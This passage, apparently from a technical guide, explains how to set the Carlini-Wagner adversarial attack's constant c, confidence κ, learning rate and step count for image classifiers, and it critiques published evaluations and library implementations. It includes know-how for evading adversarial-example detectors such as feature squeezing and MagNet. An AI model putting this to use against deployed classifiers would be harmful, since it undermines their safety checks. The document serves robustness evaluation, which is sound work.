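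Both m and G vary from one image to the next, so no single c suits them all. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues) plots the best c that the attack found for each MNIST image. These values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), and adversarially trained networks often needed a higher c than ordinary ones. The model could explain this difference, because if adversarial training halves G and leaves m unchanged, the distortion doubles and the threshold quadruples.

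The thresholds in the MNIST sweep may not carry over directly to the finished attack, because Carlini and Wagner write the objective with an unsquared distance where they report the sweep and with a squared distance where they define the L2 attack. With an unsquared distance, the condition from the previous section (c times the gradient must exceed 1) gives a threshold of 1/G, which depends on neither the gap nor κ.

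### Why a large c hurts on a real network

In the linear model, any c above 0.25 gives the same distortion of 0.5, but in the MNIST sweep, distances grew once c passed 1.

The extra distance must come from the search for the objective's lowest point, not from the objective itself. With κ = 0 the loss is never negative, so raising c increases the objective wherever the attack is failing and leaves it unchanged wherever the attack has succeeded. For any network, if the nearest adversarial example is the lowest point at one value of c, it is therefore still the lowest point at every higher value.

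At the original image, the squared distance has zero slope, so the negative gradient points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, whatever c is. As the input moves away, the distance term grows steeper and bends the path towards solutions closer to the original image. In the example with G = 4, both terms have a slope of 1 at the boundary when c = 0.25. When c = 100, the loss term has a slope of 400 there, against 1 for the distance term, so the distance has almost no influence until the input has crossed the boundary.

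Following the steepest path does no harm on a linear network, where it is also the shortest. If the decision boundaries are curved, however, the steepest path may cross a boundary far from its nearest point. The distance term can then pull the input back towards the original, but the input may settle in a local minimum close to where it crossed. A moderate c makes this less likely because both terms of the objective shape the path from the second step onwards.

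### The reference search

*l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) searches for c in two stages. It starts at 0.001 and multiplies c by 10 after each failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the highest c that failed and the lowest c that succeeded. If 0.001 succeeds, the lower limit is zero, so the program keeps halving c.

The default is nine runs. Each run starts from the original image and resets Adam's running averages of the gradients. Every image in a batch has its own c.

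For an image that follows the linear model with c* = 0.25, the search goes as follows:

| Run | c | Result | Distance where the run settles | Range left for c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | fails | 0.002 | above 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | fails | 0.02 | above 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.1 | fails | 0.2 | above 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | succeeds | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.55 | succeeds | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.325 | succeeds | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.325 |
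| 7 | 0.2125 | fails | 0.425 | 0.2125 to 0.325 |
| 8 | 0.26875 | succeeds | 0.5 | 0.2125 to 0.26875 |
| 9 | 0.240625 | fails | 0.48125 | 0.240625 to 0.26875 |

The lowest c that worked, 0.26875, is 7.5% above the threshold. The last run failed, but this doesn't affect the result, because the program returns the closest adversarial example from all nine runs. The program also checks the label after every optimiser step, so a run with c slightly below the threshold can count as a success if the optimiser briefly overshoots the boundary. The real search can therefore end up with a lower c than the one in the table.

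Nine runs can raise c from 0.001 to at most 100,000, because they allow only eight multiplications by 10. If an image needs a larger c, the program reports a failure. If the attack first succeeds in the ninth run, no runs are left for bisection, so c may be almost ten times the threshold.

When the user asks for ten or more runs, the program sets c to the current upper limit for the last run instead of trying another midpoint. If the attack has already succeeded on an image, that limit is the lowest c that worked. Otherwise, it is still the initial value of 10¹⁰.

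Carlini and Wagner suggest starting the L0 attack's doubling search at about 10⁻⁴ and giving up at about 10¹⁰. If the threshold were 0.25, the first value to work would be 0.4096, after twelve doublings. Unless the starting value is already too high, the first value that works is always less than twice the threshold, even though the search never bisects.

### How many search runs are worth their cost

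Each additional value of c requires a full optimiser run. To measure the effect of the extra runs, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack with 3, 5 and 10 search steps, each with 2,000 optimiser iterations. On MNIST, the attack found an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 1.41 for 62.7% of images with 3 search steps, 63.1% with 5 and 63.2% with 10. The differences on CIFAR-10 were similarly small, at most 0.6 percentage points between 3 and 10 steps at any of the four distances tested.

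The running time rose much more, from 5.8 to 16.0 seconds on MNIST and from 100 to 350 seconds on CIFAR-10, for a batch of 200 images with the iterations cut to 200. For these ordinary networks, three search steps did nearly as well as ten. This result comes from untargeted attacks with learning rates that Zhang and colleagues had tuned for each dataset, so it is weak evidence about difficult targets or unfamiliar networks.

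In tests by Rony and colleagues, searching for c mattered when the target class was difficult. They compared three ways of running the attack on MNIST against all nine wrong classes for each image. One used 100 steps with a fixed c, another split the same 100 steps into four search runs of 25, and the last used nine runs of up to 10,000 steps. For the two short versions, they first tried seven values of c and five learning rates on each dataset and kept the combination with the lowest median distance.

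| Version | Success, all targets | Mean L2, all targets | Success, hardest target | Mean L2, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed c, 1 × 100 steps | 86.89% | 2.09 | 31.7% | 2.61 |
| Search, 4 × 25 steps | 96.11% | 2.83 | 69.9% | 5.01 |
| Search, 9 × 10,000 steps | 100% | 1.95 | 100% | 2.54 |

Only the two short versions have the same budget, so comparing them isolates the effect of searching. For the hardest target, searching more than doubled the success rate. It also gave a higher mean distance, but the two means are not comparable because the fixed-c average excludes most of the difficult cases.

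The untargeted test on ImageNet avoids this problem because both short versions succeeded on every image. The mean distance was 0.99 with a fixed c and 1.58 with the search. Twenty-five steps are too few to converge on a good solution, so when steps are limited, the search succeeds on more hard targets but finds larger perturbations on easy ones.

The long version was better on both counts, but it took 857 seconds to run untargeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images, compared with 1.7 seconds for the short version. These results don't show how much of its advantage comes from the search and how much from the extra steps. Rony and colleagues cited the amount of computation the search requires as an argument for their own attack, one of several later methods that don't use c.

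An inefficient implementation can waste computation in the search for c. Cinà and colleagues found a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin loss separately. This takes two backward passes per step instead of one, so a fixed number of passes covers fewer steps or fewer values of c.

### How c changes with the units

The objective adds a squared distance, measured in squared input units, to a loss measured in logits. The constant c converts between these units, so its right value depends on both.

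Suppose someone multiplies every input by s and adjusts the network so that it gives the same logits as before. Each distance is now s times as long, and the gap closes by only G/s logits per unit of distance. Substituting this into the formula for the threshold gives

$$c^*_{\text{new}}=\frac{2(m+\kappa)}{(G/s)^2}=s^2c^*$$

Changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 therefore multiplies the threshold by 65,025. In the example, c* rises from 0.25 to about 16,256. A nine-run search from 0.001 first succeeds at 100,000, in its last run, which leaves no runs for bisection. The search now fails on any image whose threshold was above 1.54 on the old scale, even though the network and image are the same. An input range of −1 to 1 is twice as wide as 0 to 1, so it multiplies c* by 4. For 16-bit audio the factor is about a billion, as the section on audio explains.

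An implementation can avoid this by rescaling the distance term. Perceptron, a robustness benchmark with its own version of the attack, normalises the squared distance by the input range when that range isn't 0 to 1, so the same c has the same effect on either scale. A related problem arises when an implementation averages the squared changes over the pixels instead of adding them. For an MNIST digit, this divides the distance term by 784 and lowers the threshold by the same factor.

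Rescaling the logits has a simpler effect. If a network's logits are all T times as large, both m and G grow by a factor of T:

$$c^*_{\text{new}}=\frac{2(Tm+\kappa)}{T^2G^2}$$

With κ = 0 this is c*/T. With a nonzero κ, the same holds only if κ is also multiplied by T, because κ is on the same scale as the logits. The distortion does not change in either case.

Defensive distillation at a temperature of 100 makes the logits roughly 100 times as large, which would lower the example's threshold to 0.0025. The reference search would still find it quickly, first succeeding in its second run, at c = 0.01. Smaller logits cause more trouble. Dividing a network's logits by 100 in its last layer doesn't change its labels or move its nearest adversarial examples. But it raises the threshold to 25, so an attack with c fixed at 1 gets only 4% of the way to the boundary. Dividing by a million would raise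 the threshold to 250,000, which is higher than any c the nine-run search tries.

Adam's insensitivity to gradient scale does not solve this problem. Multiplying the whole objective by a constant hardly changes Adam's steps, but rescaling the logits changes only one of the objective's two terms, which shifts the balance that determines where the input converges.

### Implementations with a search and with a fixed c

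Most of the common implementations search for c, but with different limits. Perceptron defaults to five search steps from c = 0.01, with up to 1,000 iterations in each. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* also defaults to five steps. If a five-step search from 0.01 multiplies c by 10 after each failure, as the reference implementation does, it stops at 100, a thousandth of the reference implementation's limit. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a binary search that stops once c exceeds an upper bound. Two of these programs could therefore report different success rates on the same network only because one stops at a lower c.

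Torchattacks, the library behind the adversarial-attacks-pytorch documentation, omits the binary search for c because of the time it takes, according to that documentation. By default it uses c = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and 50 steps. A search with nine runs of 10,000 steps takes 1,800 times as many steps as a single run of 50. Papernot and colleagues also mention fixing c as a way to speed up the attack. The Torchattacks documentation warns that the default c makes adversarial images hard to find and recommends a higher value "like 1". Since 1 is already the default, the warning probably dates from a version with a lower default.

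With a fixed c, a reported failure means only that the attack did not succeed at that c within the given number of steps. In the linear model, c = 1 succeeds for every input whose threshold is below 1 and fails for every other input, however many steps the attack takes.

This makes fixed-c results especially misleading when comparing a defended network with an ordinary one. Suppose the ordinary network has m = 2 and G = 4 for some image, and a defence lowers G to 1. The distance to the nearest adversarial example rises from 0.5 to 2, which is a real improvement. But the threshold for c also rises, from 0.25 to 4, so an attack with c = 1 succeeds on the ordinary network and stops a quarter of the way to the boundary on the defended one. The success rate falls from 100% to zero, which makes the defence look complete even though it has only quadrupled the distance the attacker must cover.

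The image that a program returns after a failed attack can also distort the results. Torchattacks returns the original image, at a distance of zero. If half the attacks fail and the others succeed at a distance of 1.5, the mean over all returned images is 0.75, which makes the network look weaker than it is. Carlini's program returns an array of zeros, which is a uniform grey image on its scale from −0.5 to 0.5, and the network could happen to assign that image the target label. With either program, the evaluator has to check the label of each returned image, leave failures out of the mean distance, and report their number separately.

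In Torchattacks, whether the attack fails on an image can depend on which other images are in its batch. At the default setting, the program checks every five steps whether the batch's total objective has risen since the previous check. If it has, the attack stops for every image, including those that were still improving.

A failed attack by a program that searches for c is better evidence of robustness, but it isn't proof. The attack puts no limit on distortion, and for an ordinary classifier there is nearly always some valid image with a different label, so an attack that searched well enough would succeed. Cinà and colleagues therefore track success without a distortion limit to check whether an attack was applied correctly. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack reached only 86.2% on this measure within their budget of 2,000 passes. The other 13.8% are failures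 of the search, whether caused by c, the number of steps or the code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a follow-up to the same benchmark, advises practitioners to audit an implementation before using it to evaluate a model.

To test whether c was too small, the failed inputs can be rerun with c ten times as large, and again at a hundred times. Any input that now succeeds failed the first time because c was too small. If the gap between class scores barely changes even at a very high c, something else is the cause, such as a gradient that has rounded to zero or a learning rate too small for the number of steps.

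## Choosing the confidence parameter kappa

The confidence κ controls whether the attack returns an adversarial example that the network barely misclassifies or one that it misclassifies by a wide margin. A program can search for c automatically because each input has a smallest value that works, but κ has no such value, so the user has to choose it.

### The required lead

The margin loss falls until the target class leads by κ logits and is flat from then on. With κ = 5, the loss is 0 when the target's logit equals the highest other logit, −2 when the target leads by 2 and −5 when it leads by 5. The attack therefore settles on an input for which the target leads by about 5.

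The loss in Carlini's program is the published loss plus κ, because adding the same number to both arguments of a maximum adds that number to the result. With u as the highest other logit minus the target's,

$$\max(u+\kappa,\;0)=\max(u,\;-\kappa)+\kappa$$

The extra constant does not affect the gradients.

### From logits to probabilities

The softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to e raised to the difference of their logits. A lead of κ therefore makes the target at least e^κ times as likely as the runner-up. The target's own probability also depends on the number of classes, m. It is lowest when all the other classes tie for second place, which gives

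$$F(x')_t\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{-\kappa}}$$

| κ | Target's probability relative to the runner-up | Minimum probability, 10 classes | Minimum probability, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 13% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 96% |
| 20 | 485 million | over 99.9999% | 99.9998% |

To guarantee that a classifier with m classes gives the target class a softmax probability of at least p, κ must be at least ln((m − 1)p/(1 − p)). For a probability of 90%, this minimum is about 4.4 with ten classes and 9.1 with 1,000.

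With ten classes, the target class's probability hardly changes once κ passes 10, and at κ = 20 it rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the difference between κ = 20 and κ = 40 is visible only in the logits. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, describe κ as a margin between predicted probabilities, but their values, from 10 to 70, must be differences between logits, since two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Taking the description literally and setting κ = 0.9 would guarantee the target class a probability of only 21% with ten classes.

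The guarantee does not hold for untargeted attacks, where κ is the lead of the highest wrong class over the correct class, because several wrong classes may be tied. With ten classes and κ = 5, the correct class has a probability below 1%, but the highest wrong class could have a probability as low as 11%.

### The cost in distance

In the linear model of the previous section, the distortion is (m + κ)/G, where m is the logit gap at the original input. With m = 2 and G = 4, raising κ from 0 to 6 increases the distortion from 0.5 to 2. The smallest working c rises from 0.25 to 1, so each κ requires a new search for c.

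In this model, each extra logit of confidence adds 1/G to the distance, regardless of κ. Sharma and Chen's untargeted results on MNIST fit that fairly well, with the mean L2 distance rising by 0.051 to 0.057 per logit between κ = 10 and κ = 40. On CIFAR-10 the model fails at high κ. The distance rose by 0.022 per logit between κ = 10 and κ = 30, but by 0.071 between κ = 50 and κ = 70, so a rate measured at low κ can't be extrapolated.

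An attack meant to find the nearest adversarial example should use κ = 0, because any other value adds distance that the label change does not require. A higher κ is useful when the example has to work on a network or input other than the exact ones the attack used.

### Transfer to another model

An adversarial example transfers if a second model, not used in the attack, also misclassifies it. With κ = 0, the example lies almost on the first model's class boundary. The second model's boundary is slightly different, so that model may still classify the example correctly. A larger κ puts the example deeper inside the target class, so it can transfer even when the two boundaries differ more.

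Carlini and Wagner tested how κ affects transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. They generated adversarial examples on the first network with κ between 0 and 40 and ran them on the second. The share that transferred rose linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was defensively distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

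The parameter κ sets a logit margin on the first network, so the distilled network's larger logits do not explain the difference. Carlini and Wagner give no explanation. The distilled network's decision boundaries may be further from the original images, since direct attacks on it needed larger perturbations.

When Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) repeated the test on a distilled network in *EAD*, transfer from the Carlini-Wagner attack was less successful, peaking at nearly 88% at κ = 40. Their own attack, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective, reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. They ran 1,000 optimiser steps for each c, a tenth of the default in Carlini's program, so some runs may have ended before reaching the required lead. The κ values of 20 and 40 are results for particular MNIST networks, so they are not general recommendations.

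Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a proposed defence by making high-confidence examples on an undefended model and checking whether they also fool the defended one. This transfer test needs no gradients from the defended model, so it can expose a defence that merely blocks them.

### Surviving noise and rounding

Noise added after the attack can move an example back across the boundary, and κ guards against this. The κ needed can be roughly estimated from Sharma and Chen's CIFAR-10 results, where the logit lead grew by about 46 per unit of L2 distance between κ = 10 and κ = 30. Rounding to whole pixel values adds errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0011 per value. If the errors are independent and the network is roughly linear nearby, they shift the lead by about 46 × 0.0011 = 0.05 logits. That is enough to undo an example at κ = 0, but κ = 0.5 would be about ten times the shift.

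Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would shift the lead by about 2.3 logits, so a κ of 5 would cover about two standard deviations of that shift. The estimate is less reliable for noise this large because the network's gradients change over that distance. Adding the expected noise to the finished examples and counting how many keep the target label is a better test. The same applies to audio examples that must survive noise.

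### Tests of detectors

The simplest detectors of adversarial examples reject any input whose highest softmax probability is low. At κ = 0, the attack stops with two classes almost tied, so the highest probability is at most about 50%. If the network is usually confident about genuine images, such a detector will catch nearly all of these examples. This is little evidence that it would catch examples from attacks that aim for a larger lead between the top two classes.

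*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested this kind of detector on confident errors. It used PGD, a multi-step attack that stays within an L-infinity budget, rather than the Carlini-Wagner attack. It reported AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored 0.37 at a budget of 2/255 and 0.02 at 8/255, because the network was more confident about the attacked images than the clean ones.

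Feature squeezing is a more elaborate detector. It simplifies the input, for instance by smoothing it or reducing its colour depth, and rejects the original if the network's prediction changes too much. Its original evaluation used κ = 10. Sharma and Chen kept the same networks and detection thresholds and raised κ, using 100 test images from each dataset:

| Dataset | κ | Success, untargeted | Success, least likely target | Mean L2, untargeted |
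|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 24% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 91% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 100% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 6% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 94% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 2.83 |

The detector stopped every attack on MNIST at κ = 10, but only 13% of the untargeted ones at κ = 40. The attack used no information about the detector in either case.

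The extra success came with much more distortion. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.27 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.3 levels out of 255 in each colour value, and 2.83 to about 13 levels. Sharma and Chen say the detector can be bypassed with minimal visual distortion, but their examples of this come from EAD and PGD-like attacks. The EAD images go no higher than κ = 30 on MNIST and κ = 50 on CIFAR-10. The table alone supports only the narrower claim that the detector's apparent success at κ = 10 depended on that setting.

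A higher κ also weakened a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a statistic computed from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbours inside the network. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained a separate detector for each κ, which favours the defender. On CIFAR-10 the detection rate was 89% at κ = 0, 65% at κ = 10 and 43% at κ = 20, and it changed little after that. On MNIST it fell from 59% at κ = 0 to 31% at κ = 30, then rose to 49% at κ = 40. A single detector trained on a mixture of all five κ values had a CIFAR-10 detection rate between 42% and 45% at every κ, which was worse than the separate detectors at low κ and almost no better at high κ.

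The rise at κ = 40 shows the risk of testing only one very high value. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017), a defence with two parts, shows why the most effective κ can lie in the middle. Both parts use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal images. A detector rejects inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, and a "reformer" passes the reconstruction of every other input to the classifier. Meng and Chen found that the reformer repaired low-κ examples, which are close to normal images, while the detector caught high-κ examples, which are further away. Neither part worked well in a range between the two. They reported that even in this range MagNet handled more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 examples correctly, and that on MNIST it handled more than 99% correctly at every κ from 0 to 40.

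An independent test by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, gave the defence lower scores. They tried κ in steps of 5, up to 40 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini-Wagner attack did best on MNIST at κ = 15, where 10% of its examples got past MagNet. On CIFAR-10, its reported result was 52%, at κ = 20. The gap between the two tests may partly reflect a weaker copy of MagNet, because they had to train their own and could not match the strength of the published version. Both tests nevertheless found the defence weakest at mid-range values of κ.

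All these tests used an attack that ignored the defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, instead trained their own autoencoders and added them to the attack's loss. They knew how MagNet worked but not the parameters of the copy they were attacking, so they set κ = 1, a lead of 1 logit, to help the examples transfer to that copy. The attack succeeded 99% and 100% of the time in their two tests. On MNIST, attacks that left the defence out of the loss had not achieved this with any κ up to 40. Raising κ is therefore a quick first test of a detector, but a detector that passes still needs to be tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

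### Errors in implementing and reporting kappa

The most damaging error is to count an attack as successful based on the predicted label alone. Carlini's program subtracts κ from the target's logit and then checks whether that logit is still the highest. Suppose the third class is the target, κ is 1 and the logits are (1.2, 0.9, 1.5). Subtracting κ gives (1.2, 0.9, 0.5), so the example does not count as a success. The program uses the same check to determine whether a value of c has worked.

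A program that checks only the label would accept this example. Because it keeps the closest successful example, it would return an input from just after the label changed, whatever the value of κ. In the linear model with κ = 6, the distance would be about 0.5 instead of 2, and the lead would be close to zero. Testing a detector on such inputs would in effect test it at κ = 0, even though the reported value would be 6.

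This mistake is easy to make because the published formula equals −κ, not 0, at the full lead. Code that uses this formula and accepts any example with f ≤ 0 requires no lead at all. In their EAD paper, Chen, Sharma and colleagues describe an attack as successful when the target is the most likely class, which is the label-only rule. But their transfer rate varied with κ, so their code probably required a lead of κ. An evaluator can check any implementation by confirming that every returned example has a lead of at least κ, apart from small numerical errors.

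Comparing two models at the same κ is misleading if their logits have different scales. Carlini and Wagner's distilled network had logits roughly 80 times as large as those of the ordinary network. Setting κ = 20 on the distilled network is therefore comparable to setting κ to about 0.25 on the ordinary one, and the resulting adversarial examples would lie close to the decision boundary. One remedy is to measure the median gap between each model's two largest logits on clean, correctly classified inputs, then set κ to the same multiple of that median for both models.

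κ sets the lead at which the loss stops decreasing, while the constant c sets how much weight that loss gets relative to distance. The two are easy to confuse because raising either can make the result more confident, and because the comments in Carlini's program describe c as setting the trade-off "between distance and confidence".

With a fixed c, raising κ eventually stops having any effect. In the example with m = 2 and G = 4, an attack with c = 1 settles at a distance of 2, where the target leads by 6 logits. Setting κ to 20 or 40 gives the same input, because c is too small for a larger lead to offset the added distance. A program that checks for the full lead reports a failure, while one that checks only the label returns an example with almost no lead and reports a success.

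*USAD* (2026), a study of a newer detector, reports c = 0.01 and κ = 0 separately for its adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses 200 steps and a weight of 1.0 on an additional loss for evading the detector. Readers can therefore see that the attack did not require a confident misclassification, and can judge separately whether c was large enough.

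## Setting the learning rate and the number of steps

Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser for each value of c, although in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 steps. They give no learning rate for the attack, as Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) point out in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. The rates of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10 in their 2017 paper are for training the classifiers.

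Carlini sets the attack's learning rate to 0.01 in his code and comments that larger values "converge faster to less accurate results". He also warns that using too few steps requires a large learning rate and produces poor results. Both warnings follow from how Adam computes its steps.

### How far Adam moves in one step

For each free variable w, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v. With g as the current gradient of the objective and α as the learning rate, step number s is

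$$m_s=\beta_1 m_{s-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_s,\qquad v_s=\beta_2 v_{s-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_s^2$$

$$w_s=w_{s-1}-\alpha\,\frac{m_s/(1-\beta_1^s)}{\sqrt{v_s/(1-\beta_2^s)}+\epsilon}$$

The usual values are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The first average covers roughly the last ten steps and the second roughly the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, and dividing them by 1 − β₁ˢ and 1 − β₂ˢ corrects the resulting bias toward zero.

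At Adam's first step, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². Bias correction turns these into g and g², so w moves by αg/(|g| + ε), which is almost exactly α in size. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradients of 5 and 0.005 both move w by about 0.01. Only the sign of the gradient matters, unless its size is close to 10⁻⁸ or below.

The constant c has almost no effect on this first step either. Only the margin loss has a nonzero gradient at the original image, and multiplying the loss by c doesn't change the gradient's sign. Runs with c = 0.001 and c = 100 therefore begin with the same update, which amounts to a fast gradient sign step in w.

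The size of later steps depends on how consistent the gradient is. While the gradient keeps the same sign and a similar size, each step stays close to α. If it changes sign at every step, the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in the average m, and the steps shrink to about α/19. A variable whose gradient has been close to zero for a long time and then suddenly grows can take a step of about 3.2α.

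### The limits on travel and resolution

Because a typical step is no larger than α, a variable can move only about α times the number of steps. Fifty steps at α = 0.01 let w change by 0.5, which takes a mid-grey pixel, starting at w = 0, from an intensity of 0.5 to at most 0.73. If the nearest adversarial example needs a bigger change than that in some pixel, the run can't reach it at any value of c.

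A larger rate removes this limit but makes the search coarser. The slope of the tanh formula is 2x(1 − x), where x is the pixel's intensity, so a mid-grey pixel changes by half as much as w. If all n inputs are mid-grey, the first step therefore covers an L2 distance of about

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha\sqrt{n}$$

For a 28-by-28 image and a rate of 0.01, this is 0.5 × 0.01 × 28 = 0.14. The table shows the same calculation for other rates and image sizes. The last row repeats Carlini and Wagner's mean distances for the easiest target on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

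| Rate | First step, MNIST size | First step, CIFAR-10 size | First step, 299 × 299 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 26 |
| Mean distance found | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

On an ImageNet-sized photograph, the first step at a learning rate of 0.01 is about eight times as long as the whole perturbation should be. The attack can recover because the distance term pulls the input back and Adam's steps shrink when the gradient starts to reverse. For the mid-grey MNIST-sized image, a full-sized step has a length of 0.14. If every gradient reversed at every step, the steps would shrink to about 0.14/19, or 0.007, so a long run can locate the boundary more precisely than a full-sized step would allow.

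Recovery is harder if the first step crosses the boundary. The run then counts as a success even at a c of 0.001, so the search moves on to smaller values. At those values the margin loss is too weak to keep the input near the boundary. The input oscillates around the original image, and the program keeps the closest successful point it happened to reach. A learning rate that makes the first step short compared with the expected distortion avoids this.

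### Black and white pixels

Saturated pixels start on the flat ends of the tanh curve. Carlini's program shrinks pixel values slightly to keep w finite, which places a black pixel at w = −7.6. An intensity of 0.01, which is still nearly black, corresponds to w = −2.3. At a learning rate of 0.01, the pixel needs about 530 steps to cover that distance of 5.3.

At a learning rate of 0.01, a black pixel barely changes for the first few hundred steps. Near black, the intensity is approximately e²ʷ, so it grows tenfold every 115 steps. It starts at about 0.00000025 and reaches 0.0001 after 300 steps and 0.01 after 530. Reaching 0.01 takes 53 steps at a rate of 0.1 and 5,300 at a rate of 0.001. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so a short run at a low rate can change little except the grey edges of the strokes.

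These counts assume that the gradient is well above ε. In the linear example, a gradient norm of 4 spread evenly over 784 pixels gives each pixel a slope of about 0.14 logits. The tanh multiplies this by 0.0000005 at a black pixel. With c = 1, the resulting gradient is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and Adam moves the pixel at nearly 90% of the full rate. With c = 0.001, the gradient is 7 × 10⁻¹¹, and the pixel starts at less than 1% of the full rate.

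Plain gradient descent would do far worse than Adam because it doesn't rescale the gradient. At c = 1 and a rate of 0.01, its first step would move w by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Carlini and Wagner report that gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam gave solutions of identical quality, but Adam was substantially faster. They probably used other settings for this comparison, since plain gradient descent could hardly have matched Adam with tanh, black pixels and a rate of 0.01.

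In Torchattacks, the attack can't change pixels that are exactly black or white. The code limits the scaled pixel values to the range from −1 to 1, including both ends, where the inverse tanh is infinite. The slope of tanh is zero at infinity, so these pixels receive no gradient, whatever the learning rate or number of steps. On MNIST, this excludes nearly the whole background from the attack. Users can avoid the problem by moving pixel values slightly towards mid-grey before passing the images in.

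More shrinking gives a faster start. If black pixels begin at an intensity of 0.001 instead, w starts at −3.45, and the pixel reaches 0.01 after about 115 steps at a rate of 0.01. But this shifts every black pixel by 0.001, for a total L2 shift of up to 0.028 over an MNIST image. Carlini's program measures distance from its slightly shrunken copy of the image, so anyone who shrinks further should recompute the final distance from the true original.

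### Two tests of the learning rate

Mopuri and colleagues varied the attack's rate on GoogLeNet, an image classifier for the thousand classes of ImageNet. They were studying how badly an attack confuses a network, not how small a perturbation it finds, and used three measures:

- How often the original label falls out of the network's top K guesses.
- How often the new label is far from the old one in meaning.
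- How often the new label is far from the old one in appearance, as judged from the network's own weights.

All three rose with the learning rate. Above 0.1, however, they saw large distortion in the images and a large perturbation norm. They chose 0.1 for that reason, although the same passage says that their main results use the default settings.

One would expect a coarser search to produce this gain in strength. An accurate attack at κ = 0 stops just past the boundary, where the original class is still a close second, so it scores badly on the first measure by design. In the main experiments, on 10,000 correctly classified images, the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 0.02 on a summary of that measure for all four networks, while PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83. A larger learning rate can move the input further into the wrong class, which raises both the score and the distortion. At a rate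 of 0.1, the first step alone changes a mid-grey pixel by about 13 levels out of 255 if the attack uses tanh.

These results support an upper limit on the learning rate for photographs, but not the use of 0.1 to measure robustness, because none of the three measures gives a better score for a shorter distance. An evaluator who wants examples that are misclassified by a larger margin can raise κ instead.

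In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested the learning rate on the Adult dataset, which uses census records to predict income. An autoencoder compresses each record to 16 numbers, the attack perturbs those numbers instead of the table entries, and the autoencoder turns the result back into a record. The attack was untargeted, and the classifier was a small fully connected network.

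One set of experiments tested seven learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3, with the margin-loss weight c fixed at values from 0.1 to 1 rather than found by search. The budget was 500 steps, though one sentence in the same discussion gives 300. Both success and mean L2 distance rose with the learning rate, with little further gain above 0.2. The weight also had a large effect, since raising it from 0.5 to 1 increased success from 52% to 67% and mean distance from 0.45 to 0.85. The recommended settings are a learning rate of 0.1 to 0.2 and a weight of about 0.7 to 0.9.

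He et al. attribute the weaker results at 0.01 to the attack running out of steps before it reaches the boundary. If the attack used Adam, this is hard to reconcile with the distances. Even 300 steps at 0.01 let each of the 16 numbers move by 3, while a distance of 0.85 spread evenly over them needs only 0.21 each. Their pseudocode shows a plain gradient step, and the text mentions Adam only as an example, so the optimiser may partly explain the weaker results.

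Overshooting may also contribute. The learning rate does not appear in the objective, so runs that have converged to the same minimum should give the same distance at every rate. If the distance keeps growing with the rate, some runs have probably not converged. Their algorithm also returns the last point it reaches instead of the closest successful one. With a fixed weight, some records will settle short of the boundary, and a large step can push them across it. Higher success at a high rate is then partly a sign that the weight was too low.

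### Published settings for images

Published learning rates for the attack on images range from 0.001 to 0.1. The lowest comes from Xu, who modified Carlini's program for *Structured Adversarial Attack*, a 2019 paper on attacks that change groups of pixels. Vacanti and Van Looveren used the highest on MNIST to test a detector in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020).

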